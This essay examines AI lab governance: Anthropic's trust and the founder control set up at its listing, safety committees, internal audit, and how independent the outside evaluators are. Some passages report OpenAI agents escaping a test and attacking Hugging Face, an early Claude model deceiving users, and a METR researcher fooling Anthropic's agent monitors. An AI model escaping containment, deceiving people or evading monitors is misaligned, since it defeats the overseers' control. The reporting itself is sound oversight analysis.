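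A tie hurts the trustees more than the founders, because management runs the company and a release will probably go ahead if the board can't agree to stop it. The trust has a majority only when the seventh director agrees with it. The founders also need a fourth vote for anything that requires the board's approval, but they seldom need the board to act to continue what they are already doing.

The trust's power to elect most of the board helped to create this problem. Because of that power, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. She therefore has a say in choosing the director who may decide whether the trust can overrule her.

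Under the consent rule, a seventh director whom both sides accept may be less partisan than one whom either side could dismiss, and would have some protection from both angry trustees and angry founders. But the designers' 2023 account described trustees who would eventually elect three of five directors, a majority. After the listing, they can fill only three of seven seats without anyone's consent. A new lab that wants its trustees to be able to overrule management should let them fill four of the seven seats without consent.

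### Who can overrule the trust

The designers included three ways to amend the trust arrangement, one of which is a "failsafe" that lets a supermajority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. They feared that an untested body might have serious flaws that its own trustees would refuse to fix. If the failsafe requires 60% of the votes, a few large stockholders might be able to use it, while a 90% threshold would give many of them a veto.

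The listing seems to have shifted this power towards people inside the company. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote through Class E shares, which they get almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Ordinary investors, who hold neither Class F nor Class E shares, would then have much less say over whether the trust survives than the word "stockholders" suggests.

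In July 2026, Yoshino and Lemos wrote in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the trust's governing agreement was not public and that shareholders had "little-understood powers" to override the trust's decisions. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, so they may be inclined to prefer its methods. But their complaint is fair, because outsiders cannot judge how secure the trustees are without knowing who can remove their powers and how many votes that takes.

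The trustees might not be able to sue over the public purpose themselves. At $83 a share, a Class A investor would need about 24,100 shares to reach the $2 million minimum for a suit. The trust has a single share, which it can't sell and which carries no economic rights, so it probably doesn't qualify to sue. The trust agreement may give trustees other ways to enforce their rights, but a founder drafting a new agreement should spell these out instead of relying on general company law.

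The founders' control can expire. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row. The Class F and Class E shares disappear when the transition ends. The founders and employees would therefore lose their special votes about 18 months after the number of founders in the LLC fell below three, and thezvi expects the trust to run the company from then on.

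KSL reports that the board will then split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, so that only about a third face election each year. This makes it harder for a hostile investor to take over quickly, but the split comes too late to help the trustees against the present founders, and thezvi expects the company to have built its most consequential systems by then.

### The trustees, and one who joined management

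Anthropic intends the trust to have five trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs it. Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, joined in 2025. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined. Kahn (2026) reported the appointment of Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, in October.

All four are eminent, but none made their name in AI safety research. Paul Christiano, a founding trustee who did, left in 2024. Thezvi says the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That matters more if trustees have to decide whether the directors are right about a particular model than if they only have to choose sensible directors. To judge a model, they would need advisers who can read an evaluation and question management about it.

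Trustees also change often. Yoshino and Lemos say that trustees serve one-year terms, and CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reported in January 2026 that the terms of two more founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, had ended. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, so management has some say in who joins the trust but apparently cannot veto a choice.

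Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors in January 2026. On 4 August, Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer, and Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief* reported that he was leaving the trust to take the job. He reports to Daniela Amodei, who also chairs Anthropic's board.

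Nothing in this sequence shows that the prospect of a job influenced Cuéllar's decisions as a trustee. He was also clearly qualified for the post, having co-led a study that informed California's SB 53. But the trust's independence depends partly on its members having nothing to gain from pleasing management. The ban on holding equity addresses one such gain, but a trustee who might like a well-paid job at the company still has a reason to stay on good terms with its president.

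A new lab could reduce this problem by barring trustees from working for it, or taking consulting fees from it, for two years after they leave. However, some good candidates would then refuse to serve, and a small lab may badly need people who understand both policy and AI. Longer terms would also help, since a trustee who doesn't need reappointment every year is freer to make decisions that annoy people.

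### What xAI, Thinking Machines, Safe Superintelligence and Meta have chosen

Elon Musk's xAI registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the public benefit form. It had given up the status by May 2024, but this was not widely known until August 2025. In early 2026, xAI became part of Musk's SpaceX. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* says that SpaceX's stock market listing concentrated power with Musk, whereas Anthropic's plan spreads it among seven founders. Outside investors in SpaceX can therefore buy a share of xAI's profits but have little chance of changing how xAI handles safety.

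Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, is a public benefit corporation. Press reports in 2025 said that Murati's vote on the board outweighed those of all the other directors combined. If those terms still apply, the other directors can advise her but can't overrule her. She then decides what the lab's duty to weigh the public interest requires, unless a stockholder with a large enough stake sues to enforce it.

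Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, said in its June 2024 launch statement that it would have one product, a safe superintelligence, and that this business model would insulate its work from short-term commercial pressure. The company did not name an outside body that could hold it to this plan. A lab that sells nothing has no customers pressing it to rush, but its investors still expect a return eventually.

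Meta's superintelligence division, formed in 2025, is part of an ordinary listed company. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through super-voting shares. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* compares this arrangement with Anthropic's. The division's head answers to Zuckerberg, who can reorganise or close the division without asking stockholders.

Meta's history suggests that outside investors have limited power against such a founder. The Straits Times reports that the company for years resisted activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. The activists could put the subject on the agenda but had no realistic chance of winning a vote.

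Founder control can help safety if the founder cares about it, since nobody can dismiss a founder for delaying a profitable release. Zuckerberg delayed Meta's Muse model in 2026 over safety and security concerns. But his voting control would also protect him if he decided to rush a release, and no outsider would have the power to stop him.

### Whether oversight reaches a subsidiary or joint venture

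A body that oversees a parent company doesn't automatically oversee the companies that the parent sets up. If Anthropic owns part of another company, the votes that come with its shares belong to Anthropic, not to the trustees who elect its directors. Anthropic's managers would normally cast those votes under the supervision of its board. The trustees' influence on the new company is therefore weaker because it passes through the board and then the managers, and it weakens further if Anthropic owns only a minority.

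In May 2026, Anthropic launched a services company with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) says the company will help mid-sized businesses, such as regional health systems and manufacturers, use Claude in their most important operations. Anthropic's engineers will work alongside the new company's engineers. The announcement does not say how the partners divide ownership, who appoints the board, or whether the trust or any evaluator will have a role.

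Some of Anthropic's oversight will still apply to the services company. The company uses Claude and, judging by the announcement, does not train models, so Anthropic's board still decides which models exist and what safeguards they have. Anthropic may also be able to restrict or withdraw access to Claude under its supply contract. METR's staff can examine the models inside Anthropic before the services company's customers use them.

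A model that is safe enough for a chat window may be dangerous when it controls a hospital's medication orders, so somebody at the services company has to decide how much a system may do without a person checking it. Anthropic's trust does not appoint that person, and the other partners want a return on their money. Anthropic's ability to intervene depends on its votes and its contracts with those partners.

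A subsidiary that trains its own models would need more than this. The founding agreement could apply the parent's safety framework to the subsidiary, give the parent's evaluators the same access there as they have at the parent, and require the overseers' consent before the parent sells control of the subsidiary.

Ben & Jerry's offers a useful precedent from outside AI. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, the agreement gave an independent board authority over its social mission. In 2022 that board sued Unilever for selling the Israeli business against its wishes. A judge refused to block the sale while the case continued, and the two sides later settled. Unlike most subsidiaries' directors, the board had a contract with the parent that it could take to court, but the sale still went through.

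### Can these structures withstand investors and staff?

Critics argue that bodies like these lose as soon as they try to do something expensive. Their best evidence is OpenAI in 2023, where the directors had complete formal authority but gave way within five days. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told HeadTopics that Anthropic's trust can hold the company accountable on matters such as AI safety only up to a point. Kahn expected the listing to put more pressure on the structure.

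The trust's designers called it a modest experiment and said they had introduced its powers gradually and left ways to correct it. They also planned to raise the required supermajorities as the trust gained seats, because they expected to have more experience by then and more to lose from a bad change. Fortune describes a paper that compares the two companies and concludes that Anthropic's model is better, but argues that Anthropic has not solved the underlying tension between mission and money.

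Anthropic is better protected against pressure from investors than from staff. Public stockholders can't outvote Founder LLC, and partners such as Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares. If the share price fell because Anthropic delayed a model, investors could sell, complain or sue, but they couldn't replace the board. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

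Voting rules don't remove the financial pressure on Anthropic, though. The Tech Portal puts its purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, at about $895 billion. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and a private share sale brought in about $105 billion more. It therefore has to find around $660 billion from future revenue or new funding, and a long delay to a major model would make that harder.

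Non-voting shares don't remove the influence that investors have as suppliers. Google and Amazon can't vote against Anthropic's founders, but Anthropic has agreed to buy more than $100 billion of cloud computing from each. It depends on them so heavily that it has reasons to keep them happy whatever class of shares they hold.

Pressure from staff is the harder problem. OpenAI's employees had no vote in 2023 and won by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and if thezvi is right, they can also vote with the founders to overrule the trust. Many of them own a lot of stock. The charitable pledges behind their Class E votes may make them less selfish on average than ordinary stockholders, but those pledges are also worth more when the share price rises.

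Staff pressure can also favour safety. If the founders tried to abolish the trust to rush out a dangerous model, employees who thought this reckless could withhold their votes. The founders would then have to persuade people who understand the technology and often joined because of the mission. The employee vote is therefore a better safeguard than leaving the decision to the founders alone, but much weaker than trustees whom neither group can overrule.

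A founder who wants an outside body to survive a conflict should plan for the week after it dismisses someone. The body needs its own lawyers and money, enough information to make its case, and the right to explain its decision to staff and the public. It also helps to agree in advance who would run the company in the meantime. OpenAI's directors named an interim chief executive the day they dismissed Altman and replaced her within three days, by which time most of the staff were ready to leave.

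## Setting up a safety committee or outside board

Directors have a whole company to supervise, so many boards delegate safety questions to a committee of directors or a board of outsiders. Either body needs a charter that defines its job, members and powers. Five such bodies made very different choices and had very different results.

| Body | Company and start | Members | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
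| Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI, May 2024 | At first directors and senior staff, now directors of the non-profit | At first advice, now halting releases |
| Deployment Safety Board | OpenAI and Microsoft, by 2022 | Staff of both companies | Approving releases of the most capable models |
| Advanced Technology External Advisory Council | Google, March 2019 | Eight outsiders | Advice |
| AI Ethics Board | Axon, a maker of Tasers and police cameras, April 2018 | Outside experts | Advice and published reports |
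| Oversight Board | Meta, 2019 | Outsiders from many countries | Binding rulings on individual posts, advice on policy |

### Mandate

Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), its committee oversees safety and security in both model development and deployment. The committee's most specific power is to halt releases, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not explained how it interprets "safety and security". Outsiders therefore don't know which decisions need the committee's approval.

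A new lab can avoid this uncertainty by listing the decisions that must go before the committee. The list might include starting a large training run, giving a model internet access during a test, using a model widely inside the company, releasing it, and restarting work after an incident. Restarts are easy to forget. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity test but advised that they did not have to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on 7 July, days before the attack. A restart clause would have put the decision to resume before the committee, though the committee might have made the same choice.

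The mandate also has to bind business partners. Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the approval of the Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to clear such releases by Microsoft or OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the model did not pose a huge risk but OpenAI needed to set strong precedents for more powerful technology, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. A partner that already has a model can release it regardless of the charter. The lab should therefore write the approval rule into its contract with the partner and hand over the model only after approval.

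### Choosing and removing members

When OpenAI formed its safety committee, six of the nine members worked for the company (OpenAI, 2024). They were the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five senior staff, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security, who would review their own departments. Fortune (2024) noted that Altman had dismantled a team focused on AI safety weeks earlier.

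OpenAI removed all six employees from the committee that September. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, all directors from outside the company's management. Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, joined in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation names only Kolter and Christiano in its announcement, so it is unclear whether the other three still serve.

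The 2025 conditions bar the committee's chair from the company's own board and require that, within a year, a second director sit only on the non-profit's board. Christiano's appointment seems to meet the second requirement, since he attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. He is also unusually critical for a board appointee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

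Neither man's position is fully secure. The California agreement names Kolter as the first chair but sets neither a term nor grounds for removing him, and most of the non-profit's directors also sit on the company's board. Meta's Oversight Board protects its members better. They serve three-year terms, and its trustees can remove them for breaking the code of conduct but not for their rulings.

Google's council shows why a company should consult people before it appoints members. Google announced eight members in March 2019, including Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against her because of her views on transgender people and immigrants, and another member resigned. Google abolished the council nine days after announcing it. Secure terms would have made the council harder to abolish, but they would also have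 kept a member whom many employees opposed. A new lab should publish its selection criteria and hear objections before appointing anyone, then protect the members it appoints.

### Money and staff

Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. The company can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling, but it can decide not to add more when the trust runs low.

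OpenAI must give its non-profit the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the non-profit's board settles any disagreement. Yet Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, even though the non-profit's stake was worth close to $200 billion. Committee members work part-time. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the company "ensures safety" and described the non-profit as a grantmaking organisation.

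The non-profit may have staff it has not disclosed, but a charter should set the number of staff rather than leave it to goodwill. Suppose the lab in the earlier example, which raised $3 billion, promises its committee two technical analysts and a lawyer, each costing $500,000 a year. Setting aside two years' costs in advance would take $3 million, or 0.1% of that sum. The committee could then hire its own people and keep them through a dispute with management.

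### The right to information

Kolter is allowed to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything management regularly shares with the directors, and any additional information they get about safety and security. This gives him much better access than most outside advisers have, but it depends on management keeping the directors informed.

OpenAI's staff noticed agents from separate tests exchanging messages as early as May 2026, but did not understand what this meant. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company took another week to realise that its own models were responsible. Even with a right to information, the committee could not have received a warning that nobody at the company had understood. But a rule requiring staff to report any escape from a test environment within 24 hours could have brought the earlier, smaller incidents to the committee's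 attention. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew about them.

When Meta's Oversight Board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. The board published these numbers and described what it had asked about, so readers could see where evidence was missing. An AI safety committee could do the same without revealing secrets if its charter lets it publish how many requests management refused and on what subjects.

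### Power over releases

OpenAI increased its committee's power in stages. At first the committee could only make recommendations. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave it authority to delay releases "along with the full board", which left open whether it could act alone. Under the clearer 2025 conditions, the committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even if the model falls within the risk limits in OpenAI's safety framework. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power.

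California also required a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. An approval right is stronger than a veto because the company has to wait if the committee hasn't decided by launch day, whereas under a veto it could release the model. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal.

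Kolter would not tell Fortune (2025) whether the committee had ever stopped a release. In May 2026 he testified that it had formally requested two delays, that its questions had delayed other models, and that management had not pushed back. His testimony is good evidence that the committee has influenced releases. But he spoke of requesting delays, while the conditions let the committee require them. The public has not yet seen what happens if management refuses.

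The committee's role in the 2026 pauses is harder to establish. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then gradually restored them under new controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful actions, and kept its largest planned run on hold. In late September it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to researchers' concerns and quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, but does not mention the committee.

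The clearest public sign of the committee's involvement is OpenAI's statement that the committee would oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face incident. The committee may also have pressed for the pauses in private, or management may have acted before the committee needed to. The pauses show that OpenAI can stop work at great cost, but they are not evidence that the committee can force it to.

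### Replies and publication

Axon's ethics board had no power over products, so its influence depended on management listening. In 2019 it advised Axon not to put facial recognition on police body cameras because the technology was too unreliable, and the company agreed. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a plan to put such drones in schools. The board objected publicly, nine of its members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

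The board's advice worked only when the chief executive was willing to wait. Its freedom to speak publicly probably helped to stop the drones, but the board lost most of its members in the process. If Axon had promised to answer every recommendation in writing before acting, that might have slowed him down earlier, because he would have had to explain why he rejected the vote before he could announce anything.

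Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's ruling on a post within seven days unless doing so would break the law. It can reject the board's policy recommendations but must respond to them publicly, normally within 60 days. By the board's count, Meta has adopted about three-quarters of these recommendations in whole or in part.

OpenAI's committee does not routinely publish its decisions. Kolter declined to answer Fortune, citing the confidentiality of the committee's proceedings, and the public learned of the two delays only because of a lawsuit. Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's incidents by 11 September 2026, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

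Even a committee that has to keep dangerous details secret could publish how many releases it reviewed, delayed and approved each year, and could give its full reasons once the company has fixed the problem. Christiano thinks the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is hard to do if the committee's results are confidential.

### Changing the charter

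Google could abolish its council with a blog post because it needed no one else's consent. Changing the Oversight Board's charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board's members, so any of the three can block a change.

OpenAI's committee has some protection from outside the company. Removing its power to halt releases would break the agreement with California, and the attorney general could take the dispute to court. The non-profit must notify the attorney general before making material changes to the committee's authority. It must also promptly hand over any material amendment to the contract that contains the approval right, but the attorney general has no express veto over such amendments.

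A company can also weaken a safety body by changing the standards the body applies. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety framework to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the first, the Preparedness Framework. The older document applies to models OpenAI uses internally and commits the company to working with outside testers, while the newer one mostly covers models released to others and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. Both remain in effect, so OpenAI has not dropped the stricter promises, but the critics worry that it will take them less seriously because California can penalise it only for breaking the newer framework. A new lab could prevent this by requiring its safety body's consent to any change in its safety framework, including the addition of a second one.

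### Would a board like Meta's work for AI?

Yoshino and Lemos argue that AI companies should set up bodies comparable to the Oversight Board. They say legislation is necessary but too slow to keep up with the technology, so companies also need institutions that can respond faster. They want these bodies to have irrevocable funding, members from around the world and control over their own membership. The bodies would apply standards that the company can't change for its own convenience, and publish reasons for their decisions. Some decisions would be binding and others advisory, but the company would have to respond publicly to both.

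Yoshino and Lemos accept that content moderation differs from AI governance, but think the problem of constraining a powerful private company is the same. That is largely true of funding, tenure and publication, but much less true of the decisions themselves. If Meta wrongly removes a post, the board can order it back weeks later. The delay may matter a great deal to the person who wrote it, but the remedy still works. If a developer releases a model's weights and they turn out to be dangerous, no ruling can recall the copies people have downloaded. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but can't undo an attack somebody has already carried out with it. Training decisions can be irreversible too, since a model may escape or be stolen before release.

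Time is another difficulty. Meta's board normally has up to 90 days for a case, though it can decide urgent ones in a few days. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. A 90-day review of each finished model would take up most of the time before the next one.

The Oversight Board also gets much of its influence from precedent. It hears a tiny fraction of the disputes over posts and expects Meta to apply its reasoning to similar cases. An AI developer makes only a few major release decisions a year, and each new model may have abilities the last one lacked, so earlier rulings are less useful for deciding later releases.

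A better design would split the work between a small technical committee and an outside board like Meta's. The committee would review evidence while the model was still in training, and the company would need its approval before taking any irreversible step. The board could review incidents, exceptions to the safety framework and complaints from employees, where there is time to hear both sides and publish reasons. A young lab that can afford only one should start with the committee, because a board that rules after a disaster is too late to prevent it.

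### Internal audit

A part-time committee also needs someone to verify what management tells it. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers set up internal audit teams, as banks and listed companies do. An internal audit team checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board, so the managers it audits do not decide what the board hears. A chief audit executive leads the team and proposes an audit plan for the board to approve.

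The proposal divides audits into three layers. Model audits check, for example, whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect how a model really behaves. System audits look at the controls around the model, such as monitoring, access and protection of the weights. Governance audits check whether the right people made a decision with the right information. An audit of one layer can miss failures in the others. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, the credit agency hackers breached in 2017, which had documented its risks and procedures but left a known weakness unpatched.

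An incident at OpenAI over the summer shows where such a team could help. The company has acknowledged that its monitors of models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". A systems audit could have found this by listing the tests in progress and checking which ones were monitored, without having to judge how dangerous the models were.

Companies can staff the function with employees, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief who brings in outside specialists, because employees know the systems and can handle sensitive material, while specialists add skills and credibility. Annual audits are the usual baseline, but developers change too quickly for these to be enough alone. The proposal therefore adds unscheduled reviews after incidents, which take six to eight weeks, and continuous automated checks.

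Internal audit cannot replace outside review, because the company pays the auditors and can dismiss them. They may be reluctant to tell directors that a profitable model's release should be delayed, and their reports are usually not made public. Outside evaluators can publish their findings and compare developers. But they work with a company only for limited periods, while internal auditors can check each month whether it has fixed what it promised to fix. Outside evaluators can start from the internal auditors' records, provided they test some of them independently.

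### Signs that a body cannot act

It is a bad sign if nobody can produce a record of what the body approved. In her 2025 book on Sam Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey writes that Altman told OpenAI's directors in 2022 that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. A safety body should send its decisions directly to the directors so they don't have to rely on the chief executive's account.

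A committee can also fail because it can't act between meetings. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend, and a committee that needs two weeks' notice to meet couldn't have helped, even if somebody had called its chair on the Saturday. The charter can let the chair order a 72-hour stop alone, and the full committee can then decide whether to extend it.

Before the first large training run, a founder can test whether the committee is able to stop work. Without warning management, the committee's chair orders a halt to a small experiment and times how long the engineers take to stop it. If the engineers first ask the chief executive whether they have to obey, the committee does not yet have in practice the power its charter gives it.

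## Choosing and paying the outside evaluators

A safety committee needs evidence from people who don't report to management, so a founder next has to decide which evaluators to use and who will pay them. Developers now usually choose the evaluators themselves. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that experts worry about the independence of evaluators picked by Anthropic and OpenAI.

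### Five tests of independence

An evaluator can be independent of a developer in one respect and closely tied to it in another, so there are at least five things to check: whether the developer owns or governs any part of the evaluator, whether the two organizations do other business together, whether payment depends on the findings, whether staff move between the two, and whether the two share donors, friends or former colleagues.

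Most of these risks are familiar from financial auditing. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and ignored signs of fraud. They also warn that many people who can test a frontier model used to work for a developer and may still hold shares that they can't sell for some time. Others may avoid offending a developer because they hope to work for it later.

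On 18 September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other "significant commercial business" with them, and no payment or reward should depend on the evaluator's findings.

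The letter's minimum conditions let a developer pay its evaluator, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings. They don't cover staff who move between developers and evaluators, or shared social circles, perhaps because both are hard to avoid in a small field. Anthropic set its own test in October. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, an evaluator must hold no stake in the company and must not depend on it financially or operationally. This test is stricter about money than the letter, since a large enough fixed fee can still make an evaluator dependent.

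### Accenture

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, on the day the letter appeared. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Faculty will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended). Anthropic pays for the work directly. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the arrangement is not exclusive, so Anthropic can add evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

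Accenture was already one of Anthropic's most important business partners. Under a deal that Anthropic (2025) announced nine months earlier, about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Claude, and tens of thousands of its developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Dario Amodei called this Anthropic's largest deployment ever. The two companies also agreed to sell a joint product and invest in a centre to design new ones.

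The arrangement seems to clearly fail the letter's second condition. Nothing in the announcements suggests that Anthropic owns part of Accenture or that the fee depends on the findings, so it appears to meet the other two. The conflict goes beyond the possible loss of a client, because Accenture also sells services built on Claude, and a damaging report could make its customers hesitate to buy them.

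Anthropic presents Accenture's business experience as an advantage, because Accenture's staff know how companies use AI. Accenture also has a reputation with those companies to protect, and passing a dangerous model would damage that reputation. It can also supply far more people than the specialist non-profits. These are good reasons to involve Accenture, but they don't justify making it the only embedded evaluator, and Anthropic has since let METR in as well.

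A lab couldn't avoid the conflict simply by hiring another big professional firm. Anthropic has an alliance with PwC, one of the largest accounting firms, which includes a joint centre and a programme to certify 30,000 PwC staff on Claude. Accenture would have a similar problem at OpenAI. BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a partnership with OpenAI a week before the Anthropic deal. The large firms make money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a founder should ask about this work before discussing an audit.

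### METR

METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It planned to fund its own embedded work at Anthropic, and CNBC (2026) reports that METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. It therefore does well on ownership, other business and payment.

METR's social ties are closer. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, and other critics question METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR grew out of a research non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, who later served on oversight bodies at both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once worked at OpenAI. Since METR has links to both companies, the links don't obviously favour Anthropic over its main rival. But they do mean that the evaluators often share a history and many assumptions with the people they inspect.

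METR's published work is some evidence against the charge of favouritism. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they could with a model's written reasoning. An evaluator anxious to please Anthropic would probably not have published the researcher's success against the monitors. We know less about what METR would do if a finding could stop a major release, since that has not happened publicly.

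METR also depends on developers for access, which a company can decline to renew even though it can't cut METR's budget. This dependence matters less when an evaluator works with several companies, as METR did for its first Frontier Risk Report, which drew on internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Accenture and METR have almost opposite weaknesses. Accenture has commercial reasons to go easy on Anthropic but is largely outside the small AI safety research community, while METR is part of that community but doesn't sell anything to Anthropic. Using both is better than using only one, provided they reach their conclusions separately.

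### Apollo Research, Transluce, SecureBio and Goodfire

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, is the easiest of the smaller evaluators to classify because it is a for-profit company with known investors. In April 2025, Anthropic joined its $50 million funding round, led by Menlo Ventures, which is also a large investor in Anthropic. A small minority stake probably doesn't count as ownership under the September letter, but it fails the spirit of the ownership test. If Goodfire evaluated OpenAI, OpenAI might reasonably worry about its secrets because one of Goodfire's shareholders is a competitor. Readers of a Goodfire report on Anthropic would worry about leniency.

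Apollo Research, based in London, is known for its tests of scheming and has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 it advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 after finding that the model strategically deceived users, and Anthropic published the advice. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, has also worked with both companies. Transluce is a non-profit that builds tools for examining models' behaviour. It is unclear from this whether any of the three depends financially on a particular client.

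A non-profit evaluator has no shareholders, but it can still earn most of its income from a single developer. American non-profits' tax filings separate donations from fees for services, so a founder can see roughly how much an organisation depends on selling its work. But the public copies usually don't name donors or break fees down by client, and they appear many months late. The founder should ask the evaluator for a current breakdown of its income by donor and client, including free computing and model credits, and publish it with the contract.

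OpenAI has said that it offers compensation to all its outside assessors, that some decline it, and that payment never depends on the results. As stated, this policy meets the letter's third condition. But an assessor may still fear losing the next contract if its report is harsh, and that fear is much harder to prevent with a rule.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

Good experimental evidence on that fear comes from industrial pollution in India. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year field experiment they ran in Gujarat, where a court had introduced compulsory environmental audits in 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured its pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

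The system already had safeguards that many people propose for AI. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could decertify them for inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, while a thorough audit cost 20,000 to 40,000. Several of the most reputable auditors had scaled back or closed their audit work because they couldn't do it honestly at a profit.

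The sample was 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 in the old system and put 233 in a new one for 2009 and 2010. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees (about $960) from a central pool. Technical experts then rechecked a random 20% of the audits, typically within about a week, by measuring the same pollutants again. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, paying 52,500 rupees to the most accurate third of auditors and 35,000 to the least accurate.

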